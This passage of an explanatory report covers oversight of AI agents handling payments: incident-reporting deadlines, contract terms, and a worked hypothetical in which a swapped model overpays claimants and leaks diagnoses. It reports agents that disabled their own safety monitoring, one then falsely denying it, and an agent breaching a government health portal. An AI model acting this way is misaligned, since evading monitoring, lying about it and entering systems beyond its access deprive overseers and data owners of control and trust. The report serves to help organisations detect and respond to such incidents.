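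The broad suspension power is useful for security because the agency can stop the agent without first proving that an attack has succeeded. But during a suspension, the clerks have to handle the letters at the agency's expense, since the contractor owes decommissioning costs (up to 25% of the order) only if the government terminates the order for cause.

The clause also helps after an incident, because contractors supplying agentic systems must provide a summary of recorded intermediate actions, sources and model choices through a documented API. The summary covers only what the system records and is, in the clause's words, "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

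The insurer can ask for the same terms at its next renewal, as Zava recommends. If the vendor will agree to only one, advance notice of model changes is probably the most valuable, because the insurer can run the other checks with its own staff.

### Incident deadlines

| Rule | Who reports to whom | First deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP, Class C | Cloud provider to FedRAMP and its agency customers | 1 hour, 24 hours or 1 business day, depending on impact | Safest to assume when the provider identifies the incident |
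| Federal agencies' own reports | Agency to CISA | 1 hour | When the agency's security staff identify the incident |
| Defence contract clause | Contractor to the department | 72 hours | When the contractor discovers the incident |
| HIPAA | Insurer to the people affected | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days | The first day the insurer knew, or should have known |
| US securities rules | Listed company to investors | 4 business days | When the company decides the incident is material |
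| GDPR | Organisation responsible for the data to its data-protection authority | 72 hours | When the organisation becomes aware of the breach |
| DORA | Financial firm to its supervisor | 4 hours, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware | When the firm classifies the incident as major |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider to a national authority | At most 15 days, less for deaths and critical infrastructure | When the provider becomes aware of a serious incident |

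FedRAMP used to require a report within one hour of identifying any suspected or confirmed incident, whatever its severity, according to Crowell & Moring's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures* (2026). The provider now rates the potential effect on agencies from 1 to 5. At Class C, FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* (2026) requires a report within an hour for ratings of 3 and above. A provider that doesn't promptly estimate a rating must treat the incident as a 5, so it can't gain time by delaying the estimate.

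The new rules may still produce fewer reports. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that FedRAMP now refers to "likely" effects where it used to say "potential", which appears to narrow what providers must report. Providers report outages separately, on a status service that also shows at least the past 30 days. The benefits agency should use software to monitor that page, because it may not get a message about an outage.

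Two of the European rows may change. In 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and applying it only to high-risk breaches, so a company should check which version applies. The AI Act's reporting duty will matter in practice only when the postponed high-risk rules take effect. Developers of general-purpose models who sign a separate EU code of practice must report serious incidents to regulators, within two days if the incident affects critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

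### When there is no attacker

These reporting deadlines start when somebody discovers, classifies or becomes aware of an incident. In a break-in, that is usually when an engineer finds an unauthorized login. An agent that exceeds its task uses its own valid login, and its first improper payments look legitimate. Staff may argue for days over whether they have found an incident, a software bug or a badly worded instruction.

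Legal definitions differ on whether a mistake counts as an incident when there was no attack. HIPAA and the GDPR cover accidental disclosures, so a letter sent to the wrong person can count. DORA covers events that the firm didn't plan. US securities rules refer to "unauthorized" occurrences, and the general federal definition of an incident depends partly on "lawful authority". A company could argue that an agent with permission to release payments had authority to release the wrong ones. This argument is weak because the owner gave permission only to pay valid claims, but it could easily delay a report.

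The best remedy is to decide in advance when an incident counts as discovered. The incident plan can set fixed triggers, such as payments at twice the normal rate for an hour or any unapproved address change. When a trigger fires, staff record the time as the moment of discovery, whatever the cause turns out to be.

### Two incidents of 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September. According to Information Age, the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

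Most of the rules in the table would not have guaranteed an earlier warning. FedRAMP's one-hour deadline protects a cloud service's own customers, and HIPAA and the GDPR mainly apply to organisations responsible for the data. The portal's owner would have that responsibility, but it can't report a breach it doesn't know about. The agent's developer is often better placed to notice, but may have no contract with the owner of the system its agent entered. The EU code applies to developers, but under it they report to regulators, not to the victim.

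An organisation that runs an agent can close this gap with its own rule, such as a commitment to warn the owner of any outside system within 24 hours. The correspondence agent raises a small version of the problem because the finance office owns the payment system, so the incident plan should name someone in that office to call.

On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

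If an agent weakened monitoring without exposing any data, HIPAA and the GDPR would not require a report. The GSA clause comes closer to covering this case because a weaker guardrail is one of the changes that must be reported, although a contractor might argue that the clause covers only changes it made itself. The larger problem is that the seven-day reporting period starts when the contractor identifies the change, and weaker monitoring delays that identification.

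The monitor has to run under an account that the agent can't use or change. The owner can also plant a harmless fake event every hour, such as a payment request for $501, and raise an alarm if the monitor fails to report it.

### Outside auditors for six developers

Both incidents involved a developer's own agents, which FedRAMP certificates and SOC 2 reports may not cover. A voluntary agreement with the White House may eventually produce some evidence about such agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These are deadlines for carrying out commitments the companies signed on 29 September.

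The companies will hire auditors a month before they know the standards, which is awkward. How useful each audit is will also depend on what it covers. In the monitoring cases, an auditor might have found the weakness early by testing whether an agent could switch off a monitor, but would have learned little from reading policies alone.

The agreement doesn't replace anything the benefits agency or the insurer has to do, because an audit of a developer doesn't test its customers' tools or settings. From February, though, either could reasonably ask its model vendor who the auditor is, whether the audit covers the vendor's internal agents, and whether customers will see the findings.

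### One incident in both deployments

Suppose the agency and the insurer use the same vendor and request the model by a general name, not a dated version. At 2:00 on a Monday morning, the vendor switches that name to a new model. The instructions include the line about resolving hardship cases quickly, and the new model starts sending money to people who complain of hardship, whether or not they have a claim. It also writes its reasons in the payment reference, which the bank prints on statements. Payments rise from about 17 an hour (400 a day) to 50 an hour. No attacker is involved. All the figures are assumptions.

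| Time | Benefits agency | Health insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2:00 | The new model starts work | The same |
| Tuesday 9:00 | A daily check finds that Monday's payments were nearly three times normal; ordinary code freezes all pending payments | The same |
| Tuesday 9:10 | An engineer revokes the agent's credentials and saves its logs | The same |
| Tuesday 9:30 | Security staff identify an incident, which starts CISA's one-hour clock | The security chief calls the responsible executive; no regulator's clock has clearly started |
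| Tuesday 10:30 | The agency's report to CISA is due; it gives the cause as unknown | The insurer asks the vendor what changed |
| Tuesday 13:00 | Staff find medical details in 60 payment references and call the privacy office | The same discovery starts HIPAA's 60-day limit |
| Tuesday 17:00 | The vendor confirms the model change; the contracting officer suspends use of the new model | The vendor confirms the change; the executive keeps the agent off |
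| Wednesday 9:00 | The official allows the agent to draft replies on the old model, with no payments | The executive does the same |
| Thursday 2:00 | The vendor's 72-hour notice is due, if the switch itself was a material violation | No notice is due unless the contract requires one |
| Friday 13:00 | The privacy office decides how to notify the 60 claimants | Notices to insurance regulators may be due, since many states allow about three days |
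| Next Tuesday | The vendor's seven-day notice is due, if it identified the harmful change this Tuesday | No notice is due unless the contract requires one |
| Day 60 | HIPAA doesn't apply | Last day to notify the 60 members |

By Tuesday morning, the agent had requested 1,550 payments. The one-day delay held back 1,200 of them, but the other 350 had gone out. If about 230 of those had no valid claim behind them, the loss could be up to $115,000. An hourly check would have caught the rise before dawn on Monday, while every payment was still on hold.

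FedRAMP's one-hour reporting deadline might not apply, because nobody broke into the vendor's service and it stayed online throughout. The vendor could sincerely conclude that it had nothing to report, so the agency had only its own payment check to alert it.

The insurer's main legal question is whether including a diagnosis in a bank reference is a breach under HIPAA. A bank may process payments without breaching HIPAA, but it didn't need the diagnosis to do so. Unless the insurer can show a low probability that the disclosure compromised the information, it should treat each of the 60 cases as a breach. Because fewer than 500 people are affected, it can report to the health department up to 60 days after the end of the calendar year. If the insurer is listed, it would probably decide that a loss this size is not material to investors.

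Before the agent pays anyone again, both teams should switch to a dated model version, replace the free-text payment reference with a fixed code, and test the agent on a few hundred invented hardship letters. They also have to decide whether to ask for the money back. Many recipients had just written to say they couldn't pay their rent, so demanding repayment within 30 days would cause further harm.
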